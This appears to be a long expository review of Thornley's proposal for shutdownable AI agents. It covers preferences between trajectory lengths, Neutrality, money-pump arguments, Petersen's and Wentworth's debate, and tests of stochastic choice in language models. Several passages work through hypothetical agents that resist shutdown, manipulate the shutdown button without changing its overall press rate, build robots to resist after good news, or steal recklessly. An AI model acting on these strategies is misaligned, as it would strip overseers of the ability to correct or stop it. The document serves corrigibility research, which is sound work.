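An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much either one is improved or worsened. People's preferential gaps are usually narrower. The customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream would take the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint.

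POST leaves open which trajectories of the same length the agent prefers. To show that the proposal doesn't depend on the agent having good goals, Thornley applies it to an agent that cares only about making paperclips, a standard example of a misaligned AI.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths need not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, because capable agents choose between lotteries rather than trajectories. Resisting might give a 1% chance of an early shutdown and a 99% chance of a late one, while allowing shutdown reverses these odds. Thornley calls these lotteries "same-length" because they give some probability to exactly the same shutdown times, and POST permits preferences between such lotteries.

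Thornley argues that a competent agent will always be choosing between same-length lotteries, because it will never give any shutdown time a probability of zero. If it did, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might accept a bet in which it would lose everything if shutdown came at that time and gain nothing otherwise.

The agent should also lack a preference between any two lotteries that are not same-length. Developers could train for this directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and three further conditions. One is that an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y only if it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. Together with POST, this condition rules out preferences between lotteries that have no shutdown times in common.

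If two lotteries share some but not all shutdown times, the argument uses a cycle. In the table, an agent makes money for its user, and the three states are equally likely.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
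| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In states 1 and 2, A gives $1 more than B in a trajectory of the same length. In state 3 the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. A therefore seems better than B. But by the same reasoning, B seems better than C, C than D, D than E, E than F, and F than A.

Thornley assumes that an agent with any preferences between lotteries that share only some shutdown times would also have preferences in clear cases like these. Its preferences would then form a cycle, which the last of the three conditions forbids, so the agent must have no preferences between such lotteries.

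### Why the agent allows shutdown

Thornley's next assumption, which also underlies the ice cream bribe, is that an agent that lacks a preference between several things will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. The agent lacks a preference between different shutdown times, so it will not give anything up to change their probabilities.

Thornley calls the resulting condition Neutrality. It requires the agent to always choose a lottery X over a same-length lottery Y if the agent finds X at least as good as Y conditional on each possible shutdown time, and better conditional on at least one. This holds however the two lotteries divide the probability between shutdown times.

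Thornley illustrates this with a paperclip-making agent that people want to shut down. If the agent resists, shutdown is more likely to come later, but the agent gives up one paperclip at the first step.

| Action | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

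An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips chooses Resist, which gives 1.8 on average, over Allow, which gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. If shutdown comes at step 2, Allow gives 1 paperclip and Resist gives none. If it comes at step 3, Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. Allow is better in both cases, so the neutral agent chooses it.

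This way of reasoning can go wrong when an action changes the probabilities. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the owner returns to a smashed windshield, they would rather not have paid. But paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, so they should pay. The reasoning fails because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windshield than save the money and have a smashed one. The paperclip agent, by contrast, does not prefer 2 paperclips and a late shutdown to 1 paperclip and an early one.

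Thornley generalizes the example with a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is better for the agent given at least one shutdown time and no worse given any other. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could nearly always use for something it values instead. If the agent can only resist in one of these ways or allow shutdown in the corresponding way, Neutrality implies that it always allows shutdown. Maximality then implies that it never resists when it has other options as well.

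### Which consistency conditions the argument needs

The last step of this argument, like the last step in the proof of the First Theorem, needs only contraction consistency, which is weaker than Maximality. If the agent never chooses Resist from {Allow, Resist}, it never chooses Resist from a larger menu that includes Allow. The same reasoning excludes every other costly way of resisting, so the agent must choose something that allows shutdown. This follows from the definitions, no matter how the agent chooses among the remaining options.

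Without contraction consistency, an option the agent never takes could make it resist when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose Fortify is a more thorough way of resisting that uses more of the agent's resources than Resist. The agent ranks its options by how many resources they use for resistance and takes the second highest, like the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. It takes Allow from {Allow, Resist} and {Allow, Fortify}, and Resist from {Resist, Fortify}. All three choices fit Neutrality. But when all three options are available, Fortify acts as a decoy that makes Resist the second highest, so the agent takes Resist.

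Maximality also implies expansion consistency, which isn't necessary for ruling out resistance but keeps the agent neutral about trajectory length on larger menus. Suppose there are three trajectories, a short one and two equally good long ones. An agent chooses at random between any two of them, but when all three are available it never chooses the short one, so it always avoids early shutdown. This agent violates expansion consistency, even though it satisfies contraction consistency and lacks a preference between short and long in Thornley's sense, which concerns only pairs.

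Requiring property β would conflict with POST and Maximality. The table shows two agents choosing among a short trajectory, a long one and an improved version of the long one. They make the same choices from the first two menus, but one follows POST and Maximality, while the other satisfies the weak axiom.

| Menu | POST and Maximality | Weak axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Short, long | either | either |
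| Long, improved long | improved long | improved long |
| Short, improved long | either | improved long |
| All three | short or improved long | improved long |

The first agent's choices follow the same pattern as the traveller's choices between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea. They satisfy contraction and expansion consistency, as choices under Maximality always do when preferences stay the same from menu to menu. But they violate property β, and therefore the weak axiom, because short and long are both choosable when they are the only options, but of the two, only short remains choosable once improved long is available.

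The weak axiom determines the second agent's choices from the other two menus. The agent can't choose long from all three options, because it never takes long when offered only long and improved long. It can't choose short from all three either. It can choose long when offered only short and long, so if it could choose short from all three, the weak axiom would imply that it could choose long too. It must therefore choose improved long from all three, and the weak axiom then rules out short when the only alternative is improved long.

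So an agent that satisfies the weak axiom starts to prefer the long trajectory once that trajectory improves even slightly. By similar reasoning, it prefers the short trajectory once the long one gets even slightly worse. Training an agent to satisfy the full weak axiom on such menus would therefore restore the completeness that the Second Theorem requires.

These violations of property β occur only on menus that mix trajectories or lotteries of different lengths. Thornley expects agents to face such menus in training but not after deployment. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger principle called Neutrality+, which ranks all same-length lotteries. The agent scores each lottery by adding up the lottery's expected utilities given each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. If every paperclip has a utility of 1, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores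 0 + 2 = 2.

An agent that always takes the lottery with the highest total chooses by a complete and transitive ranking, so its choices after deployment would satisfy all four consistency conditions, including the weak axiom.

Neutrality+ also lets the agent make long-term investments. Suppose an agent can either take $1 now or invest and receive $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better given an early shutdown, and investing is better given a late one, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Under Neutrality+, adding the payoffs for the two shutdown times gives 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for investing, so the agent invests. Developers can weight some shutdown times more than others by rescaling the utilities.

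### An axiom for incomplete preferences

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) challenged economists' common assumption that the preferences revealed by someone's choices must be complete. They did so by replacing the weak axiom of revealed preference with a weaker one, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority.

Suppose option x is on menu S. The ordinary weak axiom requires x to be choosable from S if, for at least one option y choosable from S, x is choosable from some menu containing y. Eliaz and Ok's axiom requires x to be choosable from S only if, for every option y choosable from S, x is choosable from some menu containing y.

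When the menu contains short, long and improved long trajectories, short and improved long are choosable. The ordinary weak axiom then requires long to be choosable too, because long is choosable from another menu that contains short. But Eliaz and Ok's axiom allows the agent to reject long, because long is never choosable when improved long is available.

The new axiom implies contraction and expansion consistency. If x is choosable from a menu, it is choosable in the presence of everything on that menu, so the axiom requires it to be choosable from any smaller menu that contains it. If x is choosable from each of two menus, it is choosable in the presence of everything on either menu, so the axiom also requires it to be choosable from their union.

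The axiom also excludes an agent that strictly prefers x to y and y to z but has no preference between x and z. Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority Characterize?* connects the axiom to a form of maximality in which every rejected option is worse than some option the agent might choose.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extended these results to agents that choose at random, counting an option as choosable if the agent has any chance of choosing it. They proved that an agent's choosable options are those that no other option beats, under a transitive but possibly incomplete preference relation, exactly when the agent satisfies two conditions. The first is contraction consistency. The second is that an option on a menu must be choosable from that menu if it is choosable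 when paired with each of the menu's choosable options. Replacing "each" with "at least one" makes the preferences complete.

### Telling indifference from indecision

Someone with no strict preference between two options might be indifferent or indecisive. By Eliaz and Ok's test, as Ok and Tserenjigmid explain it, the person is indifferent if the two options compare in the same way with every other option, and indecisive if they don't. An agent that satisfies POST is indecisive between the short and long trajectories, because it always chooses an improved long trajectory over the original long one, but doesn't always choose it over the short one.

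The test depends on which other options the experimenter offers. If short and long were the only two options, nothing could distinguish them, and the agent would count as indifferent. Including improved or worsened versions is therefore important, as Thornley did by adding chocolate chips to the mint ice cream.

In *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (2017), Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin propose measuring the gap in money. In their example, someone owns an asset that always pays 1 and considers exchanging it for one that pays either 0 or 2. The owner would find the new asset at least as good only if it paid 0.5 more, and would find the old one at least as good only if the new one paid 0.5 less. Between these thresholds, the owner cannot compare the assets. With complete preferences, the thresholds would be the same.

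Random choice can have other causes. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe someone who takes x over y 99% of the time. By their definition, this person does not strictly prefer x, but more plausibly the person does prefer x and occasionally makes a mistake. Likewise, an agent that took the long trajectory 99% of the time would lack a preference by Thornley's definition, although it would hardly be neutral about shutdown.

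Choices from larger menus can reveal one of these other causes. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine someone who has a strict ranking but occasionally tries the second-best option on the menu. When offered two options, this person sometimes chooses each, and so seems to have no strict preferences. When offered three, they never choose the worst, although they sometimes choose it when it is paired with either of the others. This violates expansion consistency, so a lack of strict preference cannot explain their choices.

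### Experiments on people

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they can put off a decision. In two experiments, they offered participants all 26 menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. Some participants had to pick a headset from every menu, while others could say "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants won a headset of their choice from a randomly selected menu. Winners lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second if they had deferred the choice from that menu. They lost £4 or £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

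| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 154 |
| Never violated the weak axiom | 57% | 71% |
| The same, minus the share expected from random choice | 57% | 61% |
| Never violated it, most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |
| Never violated it, most decisive third | 70% | 72% |

The difference between 57% and 71% was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two experiments, but not in either one alone. Part of the difference arose because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to be inconsistent. Correcting for this reduced the difference to about four percentage points. The comparison by personality, which used a questionnaire about indecisiveness, gives clearer evidence that forcing undecided people to choose makes them less consistent.

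About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. For 81% of these people, the model that best explained their choices had incomplete preferences, and in it they chose a headset only if it was at least as good as every other one on the menu. The model fitted 30% of them perfectly. A separate experiment with pairs of lotteries found no overall difference in consistency between people who could defer and people who could not.

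These experiments did not test Maximality, because participants could pick only one headset and did not choose repeatedly from the same menu. Someone who follows Maximality might pick x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} because both options were choosable each time. With only one pick from each menu, this looks like a violation of the weak axiom.

One solution is to let people select several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people do this with 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards. On average, 10.8 of a person's 50 choices had to be removed to make the rest fit a ranking that allows ties. For 100 people, 15 or fewer choices had to be removed, and 83% of these people had at least one tie in their ranking. The study shows that ties are common, but Gerasimou fitted only complete rankings, so some of the ties could be between options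 that people were unable to compare.

Other experiments used pairs of gambles. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe one by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer in which people could commit to a gamble or a sum of money, or wait a week before choosing. Committing to either one came with a small bonus. The researchers counted people as unable to compare the two if they gave up both bonuses to wait.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl asked people to choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or to let a random device decide. Half the participants used the device more than once, in a pattern that models of complete preferences could not explain. In a later experiment, half of those who used the device this way never paid a small fee to use it, but about a third always paid.

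The people who never paid behaved much as Thornley expects of agents without a preference. Those who always paid show that people who choose at random may still pay for different odds. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva also found that people often randomize between gambles, but noted that some theories with complete preferences can explain this too.

### When resisting is not costly

Thornley's argument does not apply if the agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, the most convenient place for a paperclip factory might be on top of the only shutdown button. An agent that builds the factory there resists shutdown only by accident, and would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. Thornley suggests giving each agent several independent shutdown mechanisms, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by accident.

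An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to build others would be to copy itself, and the copies would share its neutrality. Building different agents would probably require a training process, which people could watch for.

The case is harder if the agent learns something from whether its resistance succeeds. Suppose it thinks that surviving a shutdown attempt would show that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, while allowing shutdown still gives 1 or 3. Neither action is better at both times, so Neutrality does not apply. If paperclips count equally at both times, under Neutrality+ the agent resists, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

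Contraction consistency makes this case worse. If the agent always takes Resist when the only alternative is Allow, it never takes Allow from any larger menu that includes Resist. The same condition keeps an agent that always takes Allow over Resist from taking Resist when more options are added.

Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore make only a feeble attempt, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. This reply assumes that low-effort attempts rarely work, but an agent that could disable its button with a single command might resist easily and effectively. Thornley also suggests giving resistance a larger downside for agents, for example by training them to dislike it. Even a weak dislike might be enough, because resistance needs only a small downside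 for Neutrality to apply.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Theft leads to an early shutdown 99% of the time, and legal work only 1% of the time. The agent steals, because theft brings in more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). On average, its user gets $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this recklessness because people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

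Like Armstrong's indifferent agents, neutral agents sometimes manage the news. Suppose an agent will have made $2 by the time of an early shutdown. There is a 50% chance that it gets bad news, in which case it will earn nothing more and shut down late. With good news, it will earn another $3 if it keeps running, but people will probably shut it down early. Overall, there is a 40% chance of an early shutdown and a 10% chance that the agent keeps running and earns the extra $3.

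In advance, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only after good news, which would swap the 40% and the 10%. The agent's expected earnings given an early shutdown would still be $2, but its expected earnings given a late shutdown would rise from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free.

If the robot costs $1, the agent does better without it no matter when shutdown comes, so it does not build the robot. But if dollars count equally at both shutdown times, an agent that follows Neutrality+ would still build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects such plans to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent would not spend anything extra to hide them.

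## Choices in sequence: present options or whole plans

Maximality is a rule for choosing from a single menu. When one choice leads to another, the menu could be the options available now or all the plans available at the start. An agent that ranks every outcome and knows what is coming can reach one of its best outcomes either way, but for an agent with preferential gaps, the two menus can lead to different outcomes.

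### The money pump

Suppose an agent can take A or go on to a second choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. This is the simplest money pump for incomplete preferences in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An agent that considers each choice separately might go on, because it does not prefer A to B, and then take A−, because it does not prefer B to A−. It would then end up with A− when it could have had A.

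An agent that compares whole plans has three to choose from: take A, go on and take B, or go on and take A−. Maximality rules out the third plan because the agent prefers the first. The agent picks at random between the other two, so it never ends up with A−.

An agent that considers only the options it can still reach could protect itself by being cautious. Continuing cannot lead to anything it prefers to A, but might lead to A−, so a cautious agent takes A immediately. But Gustafsson shows that the same caution leads to a loss in a longer pump, where the agent has no preference between any version of A and any version of B.

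| Step | The agent can take | Or it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | go on |
| 2 | A−−, which is worse than A− | go on |
| 3 | B | go on |
| 4 | A | take B−, which is worse than B |

At step 4 the agent might take either option, so at step 3 it takes B to avoid the risk of B−. At step 2 it therefore chooses between A−− and B, and might take either. So at step 1 it takes A− to avoid the risk of A−−, even though it could have had A by going on three times. An agent that compares whole plans rules out A−, A−− and B− from the start, and ends up with A or B.

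### Consistent over plans but not over present menus

In the first pump, an agent that compares whole plans always takes B over A− after passing up A. If someone offers it only B and A−, with no earlier choice, it picks at random. The present menu is the same in both cases, so a choice function that depends only on the present menu can't describe this agent.

However, its choices among plans satisfy contraction and expansion consistency. It takes A from {A, A−}, might take either option from {A, B} or {A−, B}, and might take A or B from all three. These choices violate property β in the same way as choices under POST among a short trajectory, a long one and an improved long one.

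The difference matters for Thornley's definition of preference, which concerns what an agent does when offered just two options. An observer who saw only the second choice in the money pump would conclude that the agent prefers B to A−. The observer can find the preferential gap only by offering the same pair to an agent that has not already passed up something better.

For example, let A be a short trajectory with 5 facts, A− a short one with 4, and B a long one with 3. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between B and either short trajectory. But if it compares whole plans and has passed up A, it always chooses B over A−. From then on, it acts like an agent that wants to avoid early shutdown.

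### Whether past options should affect present choices

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. His argument assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Agents that compare whole plans violate this principle if they refuse A− because A used to be available.

Such agents follow a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even if they would have chosen differently without it. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers to deviate, which he considers irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to match the plan. He replies that needing to change preferences to avoid exploitation suggests something was wrong with the original ones.

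Gustafsson calls the version closest to Maximality over plans the Conservative Approach. It requires an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This never makes the agent choose against its preferences, and he accepts that it would block his argument for completeness. But he thinks it gives the agent no reason to refuse A− at the second choice. A is no longer available, so losing it is a sunk cost, and the agent does not prefer B to A−. In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson added that wanting to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the approach, since having complete preferences also avoids them.

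Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Outside AI safety, people usually use money-pump arguments to support the first claim, but the shutdown problem depends on the second. A developer could train an agent to refuse anything worse than an option it turned down earlier, whether or not the agent has a good reason to refuse at that moment.

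Gustafsson sees no reason why the principle that agents should consider only what they can still reach would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. Training does not clearly favour either view. If developers score whole sequences of choices, an agent loses points whenever it ends up with A− instead of A. It can avoid this by comparing plans, by always taking A at once in the shorter pump, or by coming to prefer B to A−.

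### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved that agents can avoid such losses without completing their preferences by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still do, then drops any that were worse than another plan available earlier. The rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences.

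The theorems do not require transitivity. They require only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference. Petersen considers three ways of choosing in sequence:

- An agent that makes a new plan at every step never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had, if it knows what each choice leads to. A similar result holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
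- An agent that reasons backwards from the last choice also avoids dominated plans, meaning plans worse than another available one. This holds under uncertainty even without the restriction on probabilities. Backward reasoning alone is not enough, because an agent that does not use the new rule can still incur a loss.
- A resolute agent chooses an acceptable plan at the start and keeps to it, so it avoids dominated plans by definition.

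Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows the rule might end up acting as if its preferences were complete, a process he named trammelling. He argues that this does not happen if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily.

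Unexpected options can make some choices predictable. Suppose an agent thinks it is choosing only between A and B, and takes B. If it is then offered A− in exchange for B, it always refuses, because it could have had A. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. Then the agent always still chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. For an agent that satisfies POST, each shutdown time is a class, so choices among the best trajectories for the different shutdown times remain arbitrary.

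### How incomplete preferences might become complete

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In its example, John Wentworth and David Lorell share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, although the two swaps together would get them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

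They could do better by signing a contract. John agrees to accept anchovy in place of mushroom with some probability, and David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy with some probability. They set the probabilities so that the chance of getting anchovy stays the same. For example, suppose they would otherwise get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. With the contract, they might get mushroom 30% of the time and pepperoni 40%, which both prefer.

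Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that only agents that maximize a utility function avoid dominated strategies. They acknowledge that John and David ignore the future when they consider each swap but think ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this could be realistic if a designer or training sets the agent's preferences in advance. They also acknowledge that the argument assumes John and David agree about which offers are likely.

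Petersen replies that the conclusion depends on how the agent chooses. The pair consider one swap at a time and keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. If they instead compared whole plans and knew that both offers were coming, they would never stay with mushroom, because they could get pepperoni. They would avoid the loss without a contract, and could still lack a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

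This defence of incomplete preferences creates a problem for the shutdown button. Suppose an agent is on course to discover 2 facts with the button unpressed, but could cause a press, later reverse it, and then discover 4 facts. Another participant in the discussion of Petersen's paper pointed out that an agent that avoids dominated plans must not stay on its present course. It therefore causes the press, even though it has no preference between outcomes with and without one. In Thornley's model, shutdown ends the trajectory, so an agent cannot go through a shutdown to reach something better. But the problem could arise for systems that people pause and restart.

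### What good shutdown behaviour implies

Wentworth (2023) nevertheless thinks that the behaviour we want from an agent with a shutdown button requires incomplete preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* considers two outcomes in which nobody presses the button, A1 and A2, and one in which somebody does, B1. A useful agent should be willing to spend resources to get A2 instead of A1, but it should not spend anything to switch between B1 and either of the others. If its preferences are transitive, they must therefore be incomplete, for the same reason as in Thornley's Second Theorem.

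Wentworth says an agent has no preference between two outcomes if it would not give up either to get the other, whereas Thornley's definition requires it to choose between them at random. An agent might meet one definition but not the other.

Wentworth's concern is that such an agent could manipulate the button without changing the overall probability of a press. The table gives an example.

| Outcome | Facts discovered | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
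|---|---|---|---|
| A1, no press | 2 | 30% | 10% |
| A2, no press | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| B1, press | 3 | 50% | 50% |

The agent causes a press in some cases that would have led to A1, and prevents a press in some cases that would have led to B1, getting A2 instead. The button is still pressed half the time, but in 40% of cases the agent reverses what people would have done. This defeats the button's purpose, which is to let people decide when to press it.

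### Acceptable plans or observed behaviour

Petersen and Wentworth disagreed about whether Petersen's theorems address this concern. Petersen counts a gap as intact if several plans were acceptable to the agent at the start. Wentworth objected that this only "frontloads all the trammelling". An agent might pick arbitrarily between a plan in which people press the button and one in which they do not, then act as if its preferences were complete. If it picked the second plan, it might stop people from pressing the button.

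Petersen replied that what an agent finds acceptable at the start shows which outcomes it does not mind choosing between. Thornley uses this in his proposal to argue that the agent will not give anything up to change the probabilities of different shutdown times. Petersen agreed that his own rule alone does not ensure that an agent will allow shutdown, and he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it also met Thornley's other conditions.

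Replying to Wentworth, Thornley accepted that agents facing money pumps may act as if they had completed their preferences, but argued that this would not make them resist shutdown. Completion can turn a preferential gap into a strict preference, but it cannot reverse a strict preference the agent already has. An agent that satisfies Neutrality already prefers to allow shutdown if resisting has a downside for it.

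Completion would undermine Neutrality only if the agent came to prefer a particular late shutdown to a particular early one. Thornley tentatively argues that this could happen only if the agent first faced a choice between those two trajectories alone, and so gave every other trajectory a probability of zero. On this argument, competent agents would not give trajectories a probability of zero and later raise it. Agents do face choices between single trajectories in training, so it also matters whether the options they turn down there affect their later choices.

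Even if Thornley is right about completion, Neutrality does not rule out the manipulation in the table. The manipulation raises the expected number of facts without a press from 2.8 to 3.6 and leaves the number after a press at 3. A neutral agent therefore chooses it if it has no other effect on the number of facts. If it also reduces the number of facts by the same amount in every case, an agent that follows Neutrality+ still chooses it when that amount is below 0.4, assuming that facts count equally at both shutdown times. This is another case of managing the news.

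### Observations that would decide the dispute

An experimenter could test whether an agent compares present options or whole plans by offering it a choice between B and A−, both by itself and after the agent has passed up A. The test requires the agent to remember the earlier choice.

| Agent | First choice in the pump | B or A− after passing up A | B or A− alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers each choice separately | A or go on | either | either |
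| Considers only what it can still reach, with caution | A | does not get this far | either |
| Compares whole plans | A or go on | B | either |
| Has completed its preferences, ranking A and B equally above A− | A or go on | B | B |

Only the last column distinguishes the agent that compares whole plans from the one that has completed its preferences. Offering an improved version of B alongside A would also distinguish them, because the agent that compares whole plans might still take A, while the one that completed its preferences by ranking A and B equally would always take the improved B.

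To decide between Petersen and Wentworth, the experimenter would need to observe what an agent gives up after it has picked a plan. If the same sequence were repeated from the start, the agent might sometimes pick a plan with a press and sometimes one without, as Petersen's account allows. But if it then gave something up in every repetition to stop people from changing its plan, that would support Wentworth's objection, however many plans had been acceptable at the start. If the agent gave something up for better outcomes of the same length but never to cause or prevent a press, even in exchanges like the one in the table, its gap would remain in Wentworth's sense too.

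The experimenter should choose the menus instead of watching the agent work, because an agent's earlier choices determine which menus it faces later. For example, the cautious agent in the table never reaches the second choice unless someone puts it there. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) also found in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard when observers cannot choose the menus.

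## Testing consistency in agents that choose at random

The consistency conditions in the previous sections concern which options an agent might choose, but a language model might usually choose any of them. At each step, the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write as

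P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. These probabilities are always positive at temperatures above zero. So a model that answers with the letter of an option has some chance of choosing each one.

By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y only if it would reliably choose X when offered just those two. Taken literally, this means a language model sampled in the usual way has no preferences. At a temperature of zero, the same model always gives the answer with the highest score, so it has a preference between any two options unless their scores are exactly tied. Above zero, a lower temperature makes a preference look stronger. If a model chooses X over Y 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares them to 81 to 1, so the model chooses X about 99% of the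 time.

### Choosing a threshold

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) defends the definition by comparing it with how we describe people. We would say that someone who always chooses X over Y prefers X, and that someone who chooses X 60% of the time lacks a preference. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) says the same about someone who chooses X 70% of the time, because a person who preferred X would be deliberately taking the worse option the other 30% of the time. But these examples leave open whether someone who chooses X 95% or 99% of the time prefers it.

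Experimenters face a similar problem with people, who choose only one option from a menu at a time. *Inferential Choice Theory* (Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, 2021) proposes inferring the set of choosable options statistically from repeated choices.

The simplest method is to count an option as choosable if the agent chooses it at least, say, 5% of the time. This fails on large menus, because an agent that chooses evenly among 25 options takes each one 4% of the time, so none would count.

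An experimenter could instead count an option as choosable if the agent takes it at least half as often as its most frequent choice. At least one option is then always choosable, but the threshold can make an agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent that can only allow or resist shutdown resists 20% of the time. When two more options are added, it still resists 20% of the time and takes no option more than 30% of the time. Resisting is choosable from the larger menu, where the threshold is at most 15%, but not from the smaller one, where it is 40%. The agent therefore appears to violate contraction consistency, although it resists at the same rate on both menus.

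Comparing the rates themselves is safer when testing for shutdown, because an agent that resists 1% of the time could be dangerous even if that rate falls below the threshold.

### Three versions of consistency

The weakest version applies the original conditions to the set of options the agent ever chooses from each menu, as Ok and Tserenjigmid do. A language model at a positive temperature satisfies all four conditions because it has some chance of choosing any option from any menu. Its choices fit a ranking in which all the options are tied. This version can therefore detect inconsistency only in agents that never choose some of their options.

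Regularity is a more demanding condition, which requires that adding options never makes the agent more likely to choose an existing one. Formally, if p(x, S) is the probability that the agent chooses x from menu S, then p(x, S) ≥ p(x, T) whenever x ∈ S and S ⊆ T. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, state the condition for groups of options as well as single ones, and call it arguably the weakest rationality condition for random choice. For an agent that always makes the same choice from a given menu, regularity is the same as contraction consistency.

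Luce's axiom, which is stronger still, requires the ratio p(x, S)/p(y, S) to be the same on every menu that contains both x and y. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) note that this condition characterizes the model of random choice that Duncan Luce published in 1959, in which each option has a fixed weight and the agent chooses it with a probability proportional to that weight. If x has weight 3 and y has weight 1, the agent choosing from {x, y} picks x 75% of the time and y 25% of the time. Adding an option with weight 4 halves these probabilities to 37.5% and 12.5%, so x is still three times as likely as y. Luce's axiom implies regularity, because adding an option increases the total weight and so reduces every other option's share.

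Language models need not satisfy Luce's axiom, even though the softmax formula has the same form as Luce's model, with exp(uᵢ/τ) as the weight of each option. If an experimenter leaves the prompt unchanged and only blocks the model from giving one of the answers, the ratios between the probabilities of the other answers stay the same. But if the experimenter deletes an option from the prompt, the model's input changes, and all the scores may change. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the axiom as something to test.

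### What a two-option test can show about larger menus

Suppose tests show that an agent resists shutdown 0.1% of the time when its only options are to allow shutdown or to resist in one particular way. If the agent satisfies regularity, it will choose that way of resisting at most 0.1% of the time from any larger menu that includes both options. With ten options in total, there are 255 such menus, and without regularity the test shows nothing about how the agent chooses from them. The agent that switched from Allow to Resist once Fortify was also available violates regularity as badly as possible, because adding Fortify raised its probability of choosing Resist from 0 to 1.

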